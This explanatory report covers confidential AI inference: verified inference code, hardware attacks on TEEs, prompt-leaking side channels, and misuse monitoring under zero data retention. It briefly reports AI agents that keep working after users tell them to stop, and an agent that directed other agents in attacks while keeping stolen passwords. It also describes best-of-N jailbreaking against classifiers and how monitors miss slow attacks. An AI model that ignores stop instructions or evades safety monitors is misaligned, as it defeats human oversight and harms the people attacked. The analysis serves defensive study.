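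The theorem does not cover failed requests. An error message or a delay that depended on an earlier user's data could still leak some information. Verity separately addresses leakage through the pattern of computation and memory access, which the equation above does not cover.

Verity's second theorem is that a response returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Otherwise, a correct response could still go to the wrong person, as it could at Venice if somebody swapped the reply key. Verity also verifies controls on how the service starts worker processes and reuses private memory.

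These results are theorems about the whole application. Kang supports them with validation tests and separate evidence about the compiled code. That evidence matters because a proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated the source faithfully.

### What Bastion proves

Llama2.c is a compact C program that runs Llama 2 models on an ordinary processor. Bastion's proof applies to the compiled executable, so there is no need to trust the compiler. The executable is also what a machine measures for attestation.

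A program normally changes files or sends data by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Bastion shows that the program can never create, modify or delete a file, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a channel that carries data to another program. The program therefore cannot save a prompt to a log file or send it anywhere else.

The proof holds for any weights in the supported layout, including ones an attacker chose. This is useful because model files have been a common way to get hostile code into inference software, and NEAR AI's attacker used a route for updating weights. With Bastion, malicious weights could make the answers wrong but could not make the program write anywhere else.

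But Bastion restricts only where the output goes, not what it contains. A program that served two users from one running copy could satisfy Bastion's theorem and still include the first user's text in the second user's answer. The operator could prevent this by starting a fresh copy for every request. The program at the other end of the pipe also needs its own protection, because it reads everything that comes through.

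### The assumptions behind the proofs

Kang states that a proof covers only the executions that its mathematical model describes. Any such model simplifies a real computer, so the theorem may not hold on a processor that behaves differently from the model, for example because of a design fault. A proof about system calls also depends on the operating system carrying them out correctly.

Both parts of Confine also rely on the TEE hardware to keep the host out of the program's memory and to produce accurate attestations. Before sending a prompt, the client must check that the software is on its list of approved programs and that the encryption key belongs to that software. A proof could not have helped Phala's customers if they had sent prompts to a server in bypass mode without checking, because that server might not have been running the verified program.

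A theorem that the software "does not write to files" comes close to guaranteeing zero data retention but falls short, because a prompt can stay in memory for weeks on a machine that nobody restarts. Verity's controls on memory reuse address part of this problem. Somebody still has to read the theorems and decide whether they amount to the privacy that customers expect.

### The distance to a production engine

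Confine's models are small. Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million parameters, while Qwen2.5-72B, from the performance tests described earlier, has 120 times as many. The difficulty of a proof depends much more on how complicated the program is than on the model's size, since Bastion's proof already covers every possible set of weights in its layout.

Llama2.c fits its inference code into one short file and processes one sequence of text at a time. Production engines such as vLLM and SGLang combine many customers' requests in each batch, share cached data between them, and support dozens of model designs. They also have network interfaces, administrative routes and many dependencies. A proof like Verity's first theorem would have to show that none of this code mixes two customers' data.

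GPUs make a proof even harder, because it would need a mathematical model of how a GPU runs thousands of operations at once and would have to cover Nvidia's driver and libraries, including the closed-source ones. Neither of Confine's proofs covers a production GPU engine, so none of the commercial services described here could use them as they are.

Operators could get part of the benefit sooner by running an unverified engine inside a small verified wrapper. The wrapper would control every exit and let out only encrypted answers to the right clients. Google's Encrypted Zone already puts this kind of checkpoint around metrics. A wrapper could have stopped an intruder in NEAR AI's engine from sending prompts to an outside server, but it could not stop the engine from mixing up two customers' data before producing an answer. An intruder who was also a customer could still have the engine put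 other people's prompts into the intruder's own encrypted answers.

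## Attacks on the chips and trust in their makers

Confidential virtual machines and remote attestation rely on the processor to keep the host out of protected memory and to keep its own signing key secret. Researchers have broken both protections several times since 2024, once with equipment that cost about $10.

### What physical possession adds

A remote administrator can run any software on a server, but that software reaches memory only through the processor, which enforces the isolation. Someone with physical access to the server can bypass the processor. The server's memory sits on removable modules, which exchange data with the processor over a set of wires called the memory bus. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, can record or alter this traffic.

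These attacks usually require control of the host's software as well. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that TEE.fail requires a compromised operating system kernel. This is a real obstacle for an intruder with physical access, but an operator who owns the server already controls its hardware and software.

### Memory encryption without version numbers

An interposer sees only ciphertext, because the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory. Intel and AMD servers use a mode called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext depends on three things:

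ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

This encryption is deterministic. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. If an address always holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer without the key. Comparing ciphertexts reveals little about long, unpredictable text, but it works on values from a small known set, including some that programs handle when they create digital signatures.

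Intel's SGX enclaves on personal computers avoided this problem by giving each 64-byte block of memory a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes the scheme, which combines the data with an encrypted mask using the XOR operation:

ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address ‖ version)

The new version number changes the ciphertext even if the data stays the same. It also provides freshness, the assurance that a block is the latest one written, because an old block doesn't match the current number. A separate authentication tag provides integrity by revealing whether data has been altered.

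Storing an eight-byte version number for every 64 bytes of data adds an eighth to the memory needed, or 128 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte, not counting the tags. An attacker could also restore old version numbers, so the processor must protect them with a hash tree whose root stays on the chip. If each node covers eight below it, the tree needs eight levels for 512 megabytes and twelve for a terabyte. A read may require extra memory accesses to check several levels.

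Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Intel's paper on the change, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), lists the tree's memory and performance overhead among the problems the company had to solve. The change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

### Five attacks on server memory

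| Attack | Processors affected | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Access to protected memory | Yes |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Possible, because SGX attestation keys are within reach |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Yes |
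| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine | Yes, for SGX and TDX |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Low-cost interposer | Control over whether memory updates take effect | Yes, for TDX |

The BadRAM attack makes a memory module report more capacity than it has, so that two addresses lead to the same data. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors as affected. Some modules let an administrator change the reported size through software, so the attacker does not always need physical access to the machine. AMD released firmware that counters the attack and recommends modules that lock the reported size.

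TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) explains that Battering RAM defeats the firmware fix by creating the false addresses while the machine is running. Intel (2025) says an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors offers more protection against this kind of attack.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption. Earlier research had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They took Intel's key from a machine that attestation rated "UpToDate", its highest status, and could then sign reports for computers that had no protection. A dishonest operator would therefore need to take apart only one genuine server to process everyone's prompts on ordinary machines.

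The stolen key also undermined GPU attestation without any break in the GPU itself. If the processor's report is forged, the measured software that should check the GPU may never have run. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran a language model service without TEE protection. The service used dstack, the framework that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice are built on.

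*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the ciphertext at every write would not be enough. Its interposer discards writes, so the protected machine continues with old data, which still decrypts correctly. The attack switched a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the interposer, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, this one runs at the memory's full speed, so a slower bus would not reveal it.

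### Attacks that need no physical access

A host can sometimes break the isolation with software alone. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) found that a hypervisor could exploit AMD's deterministic encryption by moving a virtual machine's encrypted pages in memory. They recovered passwords and cryptographic keys. AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an attacker with an interposer can still read it.

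Two attacks in 2026 targeted the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the first, disclosed in April, gave a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory. The second, *Mior* (2026), which followed in September, diverts data during startup so that the table of page owners is never properly set up, while the security processor's checks still pass. Both attacks also allow forged attestation reports. They matter more for large cloud providers than an interposer does, because one administrator could run them remotely on many machines.

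### What the host can observe

Even if the isolation holds, the host can learn about prompts through side channels, which are indirect effects of a computation such as its timing. A confidential virtual machine shares the processor's caches with the host, and the host can temporarily block the machine's access to chosen memory pages. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) combined such signals to record which parts of memory a TDX machine was using.

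The researchers applied the method to the tokenizer, which looks up each piece of text in a table, so the parts of the table it accesses depend on the text. From a single recording, the host could reconstruct prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3. A confidential GPU does not prevent this, because tokenization normally happens on the main processor. All three generations of Intel Xeon that the researchers tested were vulnerable.

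Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following the company's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* calls the techniques known and outside its threat model, and recommends programs whose timing does not depend on secret data. Both responses leave the work to the inference provider, but it is manageable in this case. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that makes the same pattern of memory accesses whatever the text, and inference still took up most of the processing time. A provider that publishes its measured software can let customers check that it has adopted such a tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI of the attack in November 2025.

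Other tenants can exploit side channels too. In *Spill The Beans* (2025), a program that shared a processor's cache with a language model recovered 80 to 90% of a randomly generated access key, but only about 40% of English text, from one observation. The attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) required only the ability to send requests. A faster response suggested that the beginning of a prompt was already in the key-value cache, so an attacker could guess another customer's prompt piece by piece. A separate cache for each customer would stop this, but the operator would have to process shared text once per customer.

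Anyone who can watch the encrypted connection can also infer something about a response from its length and timing. CyberInsider describes Whisper Leak, an attack in which Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to recognize sensitive topics from packet sizes and intervals. They collected more than 21,000 queries for each of 28 models. The leak occurs outside the TEE, so confidential hardware does not prevent it. Padding packets and grouping tokens, as described earlier, would reduce it.

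### The chipmakers' threat model

Intel and AMD say that their protections do not cover physical attacks on the memory bus. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the TEE.fail attack. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against replayed data when the attacker has physical access. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, cannot fix the encryption engine.

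Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud host's physical security but not the AI company that rents the machines, because that company's staff cannot attach an interposer in the host's data centre. It is not acceptable when the operator the customer wants to keep out also owns the hardware, because that operator then has a cheap way in. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, says that maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance could also provide physical access to a motherboard.

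AMD sometimes acts on attacks outside its threat model. In December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a physical attack on the company's security processor, as an additional layer of defence. AMD could fix that flaw because it was in firmware, but the weakness in memory encryption will remain for the life of the servers.

### Proving who has the machine

A customer can reduce the risk by accepting only machines in a physically secure place, but an ordinary attestation report does not include the machine's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, found that Microsoft Azure signed a statement tying a confidential virtual machine to its cloud, but Google Cloud did not do so for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. The engineer could run Google's published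 firmware in a basement and produce a similar report. Google was reportedly working on linking the reports to its own machines.

Intel has designed a common format, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a host signs the identifier of each processor it controls. Resetting the processor changes the identifier and invalidates old endorsements, which helps after a key is stolen. Intel had not yet released the necessary tools when the analysis appeared. The method described in *Proof of Cloud* instead links the processor to the cloud through a virtual TPM. A separate alliance of the same name sends people to confirm that a provider holds particular processors. Each check takes time, and neither of the alliance's planned automated levels was operating.

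An endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, so the cloud host's signature does not help a customer who suspects the host. Outside witnesses are more useful, although their visit does not rule out an interposer installed later.

### Apple's physical checks

Apple includes a sophisticated physical attacker in the threat model for Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It images each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources. These checks address the supply chain as well as the data centre, since an interposer could be installed before delivery, as The Hacker News (2025) noted in its report on WireTap. Apple relies on target diffusion for attacks that the checks miss.

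Apple cannot inspect Google's servers during manufacture in the same way, so it relies on its hardware ledger and, for sensitive components, on at least two independent roots of trust. The servers include Google's Titan security chip alongside the Intel and Nvidia hardware. To forge a complete set of evidence, an attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need to steal the second vendor's key or deceive its chip.

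A second root of trust makes evidence harder to forge but does not strengthen memory encryption. An interposer in a genuine, registered server could still interfere with the server's data while both chips correctly reported the approved software. Apple therefore still depends on Google's physical security.

Apple's design addresses side channels and attacks like Fabricked more directly. Its publication rules and ban on privileged access also cover the host's software, so an administrator would have to get attack code past those controls before using it against a virtual machine. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop such attacks.

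### Recovering after a break

Chipmakers can fix many software flaws, and attestation can show that a machine has the fix. After researchers found a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode signatures, AMD released updates that a confidential virtual machine can verify through its attestation report.

AMD tries to ensure that keys stolen from old firmware become useless after an update. Each processor contains a secret root seed, from which it derives one seed for each of 256 security versions:

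seed 255 = root seed
seed n − 1 = hash(seed n)

Firmware at version 10 receives seed 10. It can compute the seeds for all earlier versions, but it would have to reverse the hash to obtain seed 11. If someone breaks version 10, AMD can release version 11, and customers can reject reports from older versions.

The scheme fails if the attacker obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from a third-generation EPYC processor using only software. They loaded old firmware that they could control, then exploited missing write protection on the circuits that store the seed. The seed let them forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

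AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked the first step since 2021. But a hostile host can reinstall older firmware, and the faulty startup code is permanently built into the chip. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second flaw needed no action because it depended on the first. That reply is unconvincing because version-specific keys exist to protect customers after someone breaks old firmware. A cautious customer would stop accepting this generation of processor, because its reports cannot show whether somebody has already taken the seed.

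Recovery from a bus attack is also difficult. TEE.fail extracted a key from a fully updated machine, so customers cannot protect themselves by requiring a newer version. Intel can revoke a processor's certificate if it knows the key was stolen, but a careful attacker would keep the theft secret.

### Signing keys and legal compulsion

A chipmaker could undermine attestation even if the chip had no flaws, by certifying a key that does not belong to a genuine processor or signing firmware that exposes memory. Outside reviews reduce the risk of accidental faults. Google has reviewed two versions of Intel's TDX, and the first review, done with Intel, found several vulnerabilities. AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and an outside researcher then found further errors. But customers cannot rebuild a processor to check that it matches its design.

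A government might also compel a company to help. US agencies use national security letters to demand records, often with an order not to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The letters cover limited records, such as subscriber and billing details, so *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* goes too far in suggesting that agencies could use them to get signing keys. A demand for a key or altered firmware would need another legal power. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, which left the limits of such orders unsettled.

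In the engineer's broader scenario, a cloud host could redirect a customer's traffic, and a chipmaker could supply the keys to forge a report for the machine that receives it. The engineer believes that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the necessary key material, but calls this speculative. The keys alone would not decrypt the memory of a TDX machine that was already running, because each virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key.

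On PCC's original servers, Apple designs the chip, signs the software and operates the machines, so a government would need to compel only one company. On Google Cloud, it would probably need help from several, but all of them are American, so one government could approach them all. Moving some servers abroad would not solve this for every user, because any machine that processes a prompt has to decrypt it, and the government of the country where the machine is located could pressure whoever runs it.

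## Detecting misuse without reading requests

If an operator cannot read customers' requests, it also cannot read those from a customer planning a cyberattack. Model developers find misuse partly by examining what customers send, and some misuse is apparent only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also mentions AI agents that keep working after their user has told them to stop.

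A system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the Chinese trade site CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). But a provider that offers zero data retention (ZDR) has promised by contract to keep nothing.

Providers have four main ways to deal with this conflict. They can run a classifier inside the TEE that sorts requests into harmless and suspicious ones, and discard each request afterwards. They can have software review requests stored in the customer's own cloud account. They can store requests on their own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Or they can keep ordinary logs that their staff may open.

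### An attack in fifty questions

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack.

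Suppose an attacker steals an employee's login to a software company's AI account. Over 25 days, the attacker asks fifty questions about one electricity supplier's network. Each is one a network engineer might ask, such as which remote-access product the supplier uses or what that product logs.

Suppose also that each question is 1.3 times as common among attackers as among ordinary users, and that one user in a million is an attacker. After one question, the odds that this user is an attacker are only 1.3 in a million. If the fifty clues are independent, they multiply the odds by

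1.3⁵⁰ ≈ 498,000

The odds are then about one to two, or a probability of one in three. This calculation exaggerates the effect because one person's questions tend to resemble each other, but it shows how fifty weak clues can add up to a strong one.

### Classifying single requests inside the TEE

A classifier that runs beside the inference engine in a confidential virtual machine can read the prompt and the response without exposing either to the operator. If someone asks for working malware, the classifier can block the answer. The operator learns at most how many requests were blocked.

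This classifier would let all fifty questions through because none of them is suspicious alone. Because it keeps no record of earlier requests, it is also vulnerable to "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request until one version succeeds. If the classifier misses one version in 200, an attacker who tries 400 has an 87% chance of success.

The TEE could store a number for each account instead of the text of its requests. A count of blocked requests would expose best-of-N attempts, and a running suspicion score could rise slightly with each question in a series of fifty. But reviewers would have no text to check the score against, and the score could miss connections between questions, such as all fifty being about the same supplier. Both methods also require the TEE to link requests from the same user, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute deliberately hides that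 link.

A user whose request the classifier wrongly blocked has little evidence for an appeal, because the TEE has discarded the request. The user may have a copy but cannot prove that it is the text the classifier checked. The TEE could solve this by giving the user a signed receipt containing the classifier's version, the verdict and a hash of the request.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has required business customers to let it keep their conversations with its strongest models for 30 days. The rule applies to all models in its most capable class, Mythos, and to future models of similar ability, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*.

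In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and that it might lose business if competitors did not follow. But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests," according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic has also seen attackers use stolen business accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually, so a provider has to watch for abnormal behaviour over a longer period.

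With this rule, Anthropic's software can compare all fifty questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and that approved staff can read them through a logged process. A customer who appeals can therefore ask the reviewer to look at the full exchange.

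Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not explained why it needs 30 days in particular. The length matters because an attacker can work slowly. If the fifty questions were spread evenly over 100 days, any 30-day window would contain only 15 of them. Those 15 would multiply the odds by 1.3¹⁵, or about 51, bringing them to about 51 in a million.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

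Thieves and courts can also obtain stored conversations. In 2025, the court in *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because the company had never kept their data.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026 and began releasing it to API customers in phases on 22 September. PSP is one of two parts of a privacy package for businesses. The other, Private Inference, is in alpha testing, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

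According to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's implementation guide, PSP encrypts the prompt and response when a classifier refers an exchange for further review or a sampling rule selects one. It writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record but no copy.

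Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff do not get access to the text, even after an alert.

Customers can also manage an encryption key, so that OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the records. In OpenAI's general system for customer-managed keys, OpenAI generates a key for the data, and a master key in the customer's key service protects it. Once the customer grants permission, OpenAI's software can use that service to encrypt and decrypt. An employee who has only a copy of the storage cannot read the records, but the monitoring software still can. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also distinguishes between what employees can see and what a company's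 systems can see.

PSP could miss the attack on the electricity supplier because it saves only some exchanges. If the classifier labels all fifty questions harmless, the sampling rule determines whether they are stored. At a hypothetical sampling rate of 2%, the chance that the system stores none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the chance that it stores at least two, the minimum for a comparison, is 26%. OpenAI could make the classifier refer any question about network security, but customers would then have to store far more of their employees' ordinary work.

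### Appeals and exceptions under PSP

A customer who disagrees with an alert can investigate it with its own records and choose whether to show them to OpenAI. Gogia says that PSP is not a forensic record and that OpenAI does not present it as one.

The customer needs to save copies quickly because the stored records expire after 30 days. OpenAI needs to verify that the customer has not altered the records or left out the most damaging ones. It could do this without having seen the text beforehand if its index included a hash of each record.

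The August post also promised a version in which OpenAI stores the text on its own servers under keys the customer controls. The closest option in OpenAI's current rules is Private Retention. OpenAI can impose it on a ZDR customer by declaring a model ineligible for ZDR and notifying that customer in writing. OpenAI then keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs, which its staff may not review unless the law requires it. The rules refer to an appendix of the PSP white paper for details and do not themselves specify who holds the keys.

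Another option, Safety Retention, does allow staff to read exchanges that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose it, again with notice, when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer with ZDR therefore has no permanent guarantee that OpenAI will not read its requests to a given model.

The exception for suspected child sexual abuse material applies under every option. US law requires providers to report apparent cases. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it.

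### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored conversations to the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR.

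Anthropic's software reviews a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go to the customer's own staff. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are options that the customer turns on separately.

EFS entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, writes that each flag produces a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can download. It contains no prompts or responses, so the team looks those up in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Microsoft's Foundry service did not yet support EFS.

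EFS works well for the stolen login. The software company's security team receives the flag, asks the employee about the questions, learns that someone else sent them and blocks the login. The team can do this faster than Anthropic's staff because it knows what the employee is working on. But the company has to assign people to handle these flags.

EFS works less well if the software company itself is planning the attack, because the attackers then learn from the flag that the monitor has detected them. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens in this case. Under PSP, OpenAI also receives the category and severity, so it could suspend the account even if the customer ignored the alert.

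The table shows how each design would handle the fifty questions.

| Design | Would it detect the attack? | Who learns of it? | What remains for an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in a TEE, single requests | No | Nobody | The user's own copy, which proves little without a signed receipt |
| PSP with customer storage | Only if it stores enough of the questions | The customer; OpenAI learns the category and severity | Records in the customer's storage for 30 days |
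| EFS with customer storage | Probably, if enough questions fall within the window | The customer's security team | Conversations in the customer's storage |
| Provider storage under customer keys | As for PSP | The customer; the provider learns the category and severity | Encrypted records, while the customer's keys remain available |
| Ordinary retention by the provider | Probably, if enough questions fall within the window | The provider and its reviewers | The full text, in the provider's hands |

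OpenAI and Anthropic both want to catch misuse that spans several accounts. For example, an attacker with logins from five customer companies could send ten questions through each. If each customer has its own storage, the monitor would have to combine text, or a summary of it, from companies that have each been told their data stays under their control.

### How much an alert can reveal

An alert that gives only a category and a severity level contains very little information. With eight categories and four levels, there are 32 possible alerts, so each carries at most five bits, while an eight-kilobyte prompt takes up 64,000. An accurate alert still reveals something, because "biological weapons, high" next to a hospital's name might start a rumour, but nobody could reconstruct the prompt from it.

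An operator who can alter the classifier can use its alerts to learn what requests contain. For example, an employee could program it to raise a "fraud, low" alert whenever a document mentions a planned merger. The alerts would look the same as before, and no one at the operator would see any text, but the employee would learn which customers were preparing mergers. A government that could not obtain the prompts could instead demand that the operator add a new alert category.

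Stored records make such a search much more powerful because the operator can run new classifiers on the same text. Suppose a company has drafted a confidential bid of up to $1,048,576. A classifier that raises an alert for bids above $524,288 halves the range of possible amounts. By changing the threshold each time, the operator can find the exact dollar amount in 20 runs, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If the classifier uses all 32 alerts to divide the range, four runs are enough, because 32⁴ is also 1,048,576.

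A classifier that processes each request only once, with nothing stored, can produce at most one five-bit answer about it. Storing records under customer-managed keys does not provide the same protection if the customer's key service decrypts them whenever the provider's software calls it.

The exception for child abuse images can leak much more data, because it sends a whole image to a human reviewer. Someone who changed the classifier that detects these images could make it flag scanned contracts or medical images.

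### Attesting the classifier and its updates

A customer needs to verify the classifier as well as the inference engine. The measurement has to cover the classifier's weights, its thresholds, the list of categories, the sampling rule and the addresses that receive alerts. If the classifier is a language model, the measurement must also cover its written instructions. Otherwise, an operator could change what the classifier searches for by editing one sentence, without changing the hash of the weights.

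Customer-managed keys could help enforce this if the key service released a key only to a machine whose attestation report matches an approved classifier, as Confidential AI's key broker does for model weights. In the setup OpenAI's help page describes, the customer gives permission to OpenAI's identity rather than to one measured program, so the key service would handle a request from an altered classifier like any other.

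Updates are the hardest part. Attackers keep changing their methods, and a provider may want to deploy a new classifier within hours. Waiting for customers to review it first could take too long, as with urgent security fixes. Publishing the classifier would let customers inspect it, but would also let attackers test prompts against it in private until some passed.

A provider could instead keep the weights secret but log every version publicly, as Apple does with PCC's software. This would prevent it from secretly using a special classifier on one customer. Independent auditors could examine the weights and instructions under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would still have to trust the auditors, and an urgent update might run for days before the auditors reviewed it.

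A small public program around the classifier could also limit what leaves the TEE. If it allowed one of the 32 alerts per customer per day, even a malicious classifier could send out only about 150 bits (19 bytes) per customer in 30 days. That is still enough to leak the confidential bid in four days, so the classifier would still need inspection, though less urgently.

Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions attestation of the monitoring software. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

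### Whether people have to read flagged requests

The main argument for human review is that classifiers make mistakes, and most users are innocent. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and a classifier catches every attacker but also flags one innocent user in a thousand. Among 100,000 users, it flags one attacker and about 100 innocent people. If the provider automatically suspended everyone flagged, about 99% of the suspensions would be wrong.

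Anthropic accepts that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Its customers did not dispute this, but many wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees. Law firms have privileged documents, and drug companies have safety reports that only certain people may see. Their staff already have the necessary training and clearance, and they know whether a suspicious series of questions belongs to an authorised security test.

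The provider's investigators, by contrast, can compare cases from many customers. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Investigators probably could not have reconstructed this from only categories and severity levels. Those who read real attacks can also improve the classifiers, whereas a provider that sees only alerts may not notice when a classifier starts to miss a new attack method.

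OpenAI argues that automated systems can find these patterns and that customers can share text when an investigation needs it. Honest customers would probably cooperate after a serious alert. A malicious customer would refuse, but the provider could close the account in response.

The two companies' practices are now closer than their statements in August suggested. Anthropic no longer requires its own staff to review flags for EFS customers. OpenAI promises that its staff will not read ZDR customers' text but reserves the right to require human review in severe cases. Both positions imply that somebody has to read some flagged requests, though not that the provider's employees must do so routinely. Neither company's announcement includes figures on how many attacks the company catches with and without its own reviewers, which would be better evidence.

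## What the main services let an outsider check

Providers combine these methods in different ways, so some services let customers check far more than others. The table compares nine services and designs, and a planned addition to one of them, on the same tests. The column on operator access is based on the companies' own accounts. A dash means there is no clear public information.

| Service | Status | Operator shut out? | Who checks before sending? | Published software | Public log | Research on live machines | Who must still be trusted |
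|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Shipped, 2024 | Yes | Apple's device software | All binaries, some source | Yes | No, a virtual copy on a Mac | Apple, relay company |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Preview, June 2026 | Yes, in stages | Apple's device software | Binaries promised | Hardware ledger, outside access unclear | Promised | Apple, Google, Intel, Nvidia |
| Google Private AI Compute | Shipped, November 2025 | Yes | Google's device software, for the first server | Hashes; auditors see the code | Yes | Promised | Google, AMD, relay companies |
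| Its persistent memory | Promised, September 2026 | Yes | Google's device software | As above | Yes | – | As above |
| Meta Private Processing | Shipped; audit August 2025 | Yes | WhatsApp | Image not reproducible at the audit | Yes, dependent on one honest party | – | Meta, AMD, Nvidia, log keeper |
| Tinfoil | Shipped, as of 2026 | Yes | Tinfoil's client | Source | Yes | – | Chipmakers, author of the client |
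| Cohere Model Vault, Encrypted tier | Shipped, September 2026 | Yes | The customer | Source promised | – | – | Cohere, Intel, Nvidia, sometimes AMD |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Alpha test, November 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's trusted virtual machines | Research design, June 2025 | Partly | A key server | – | – | – | Anthropic, its cloud hosts |
| Amazon Bedrock (Mantle) | Shipped; described December 2025 | Yes, but some models keep copies | Nobody | – | – | – | AWS, its assessors |

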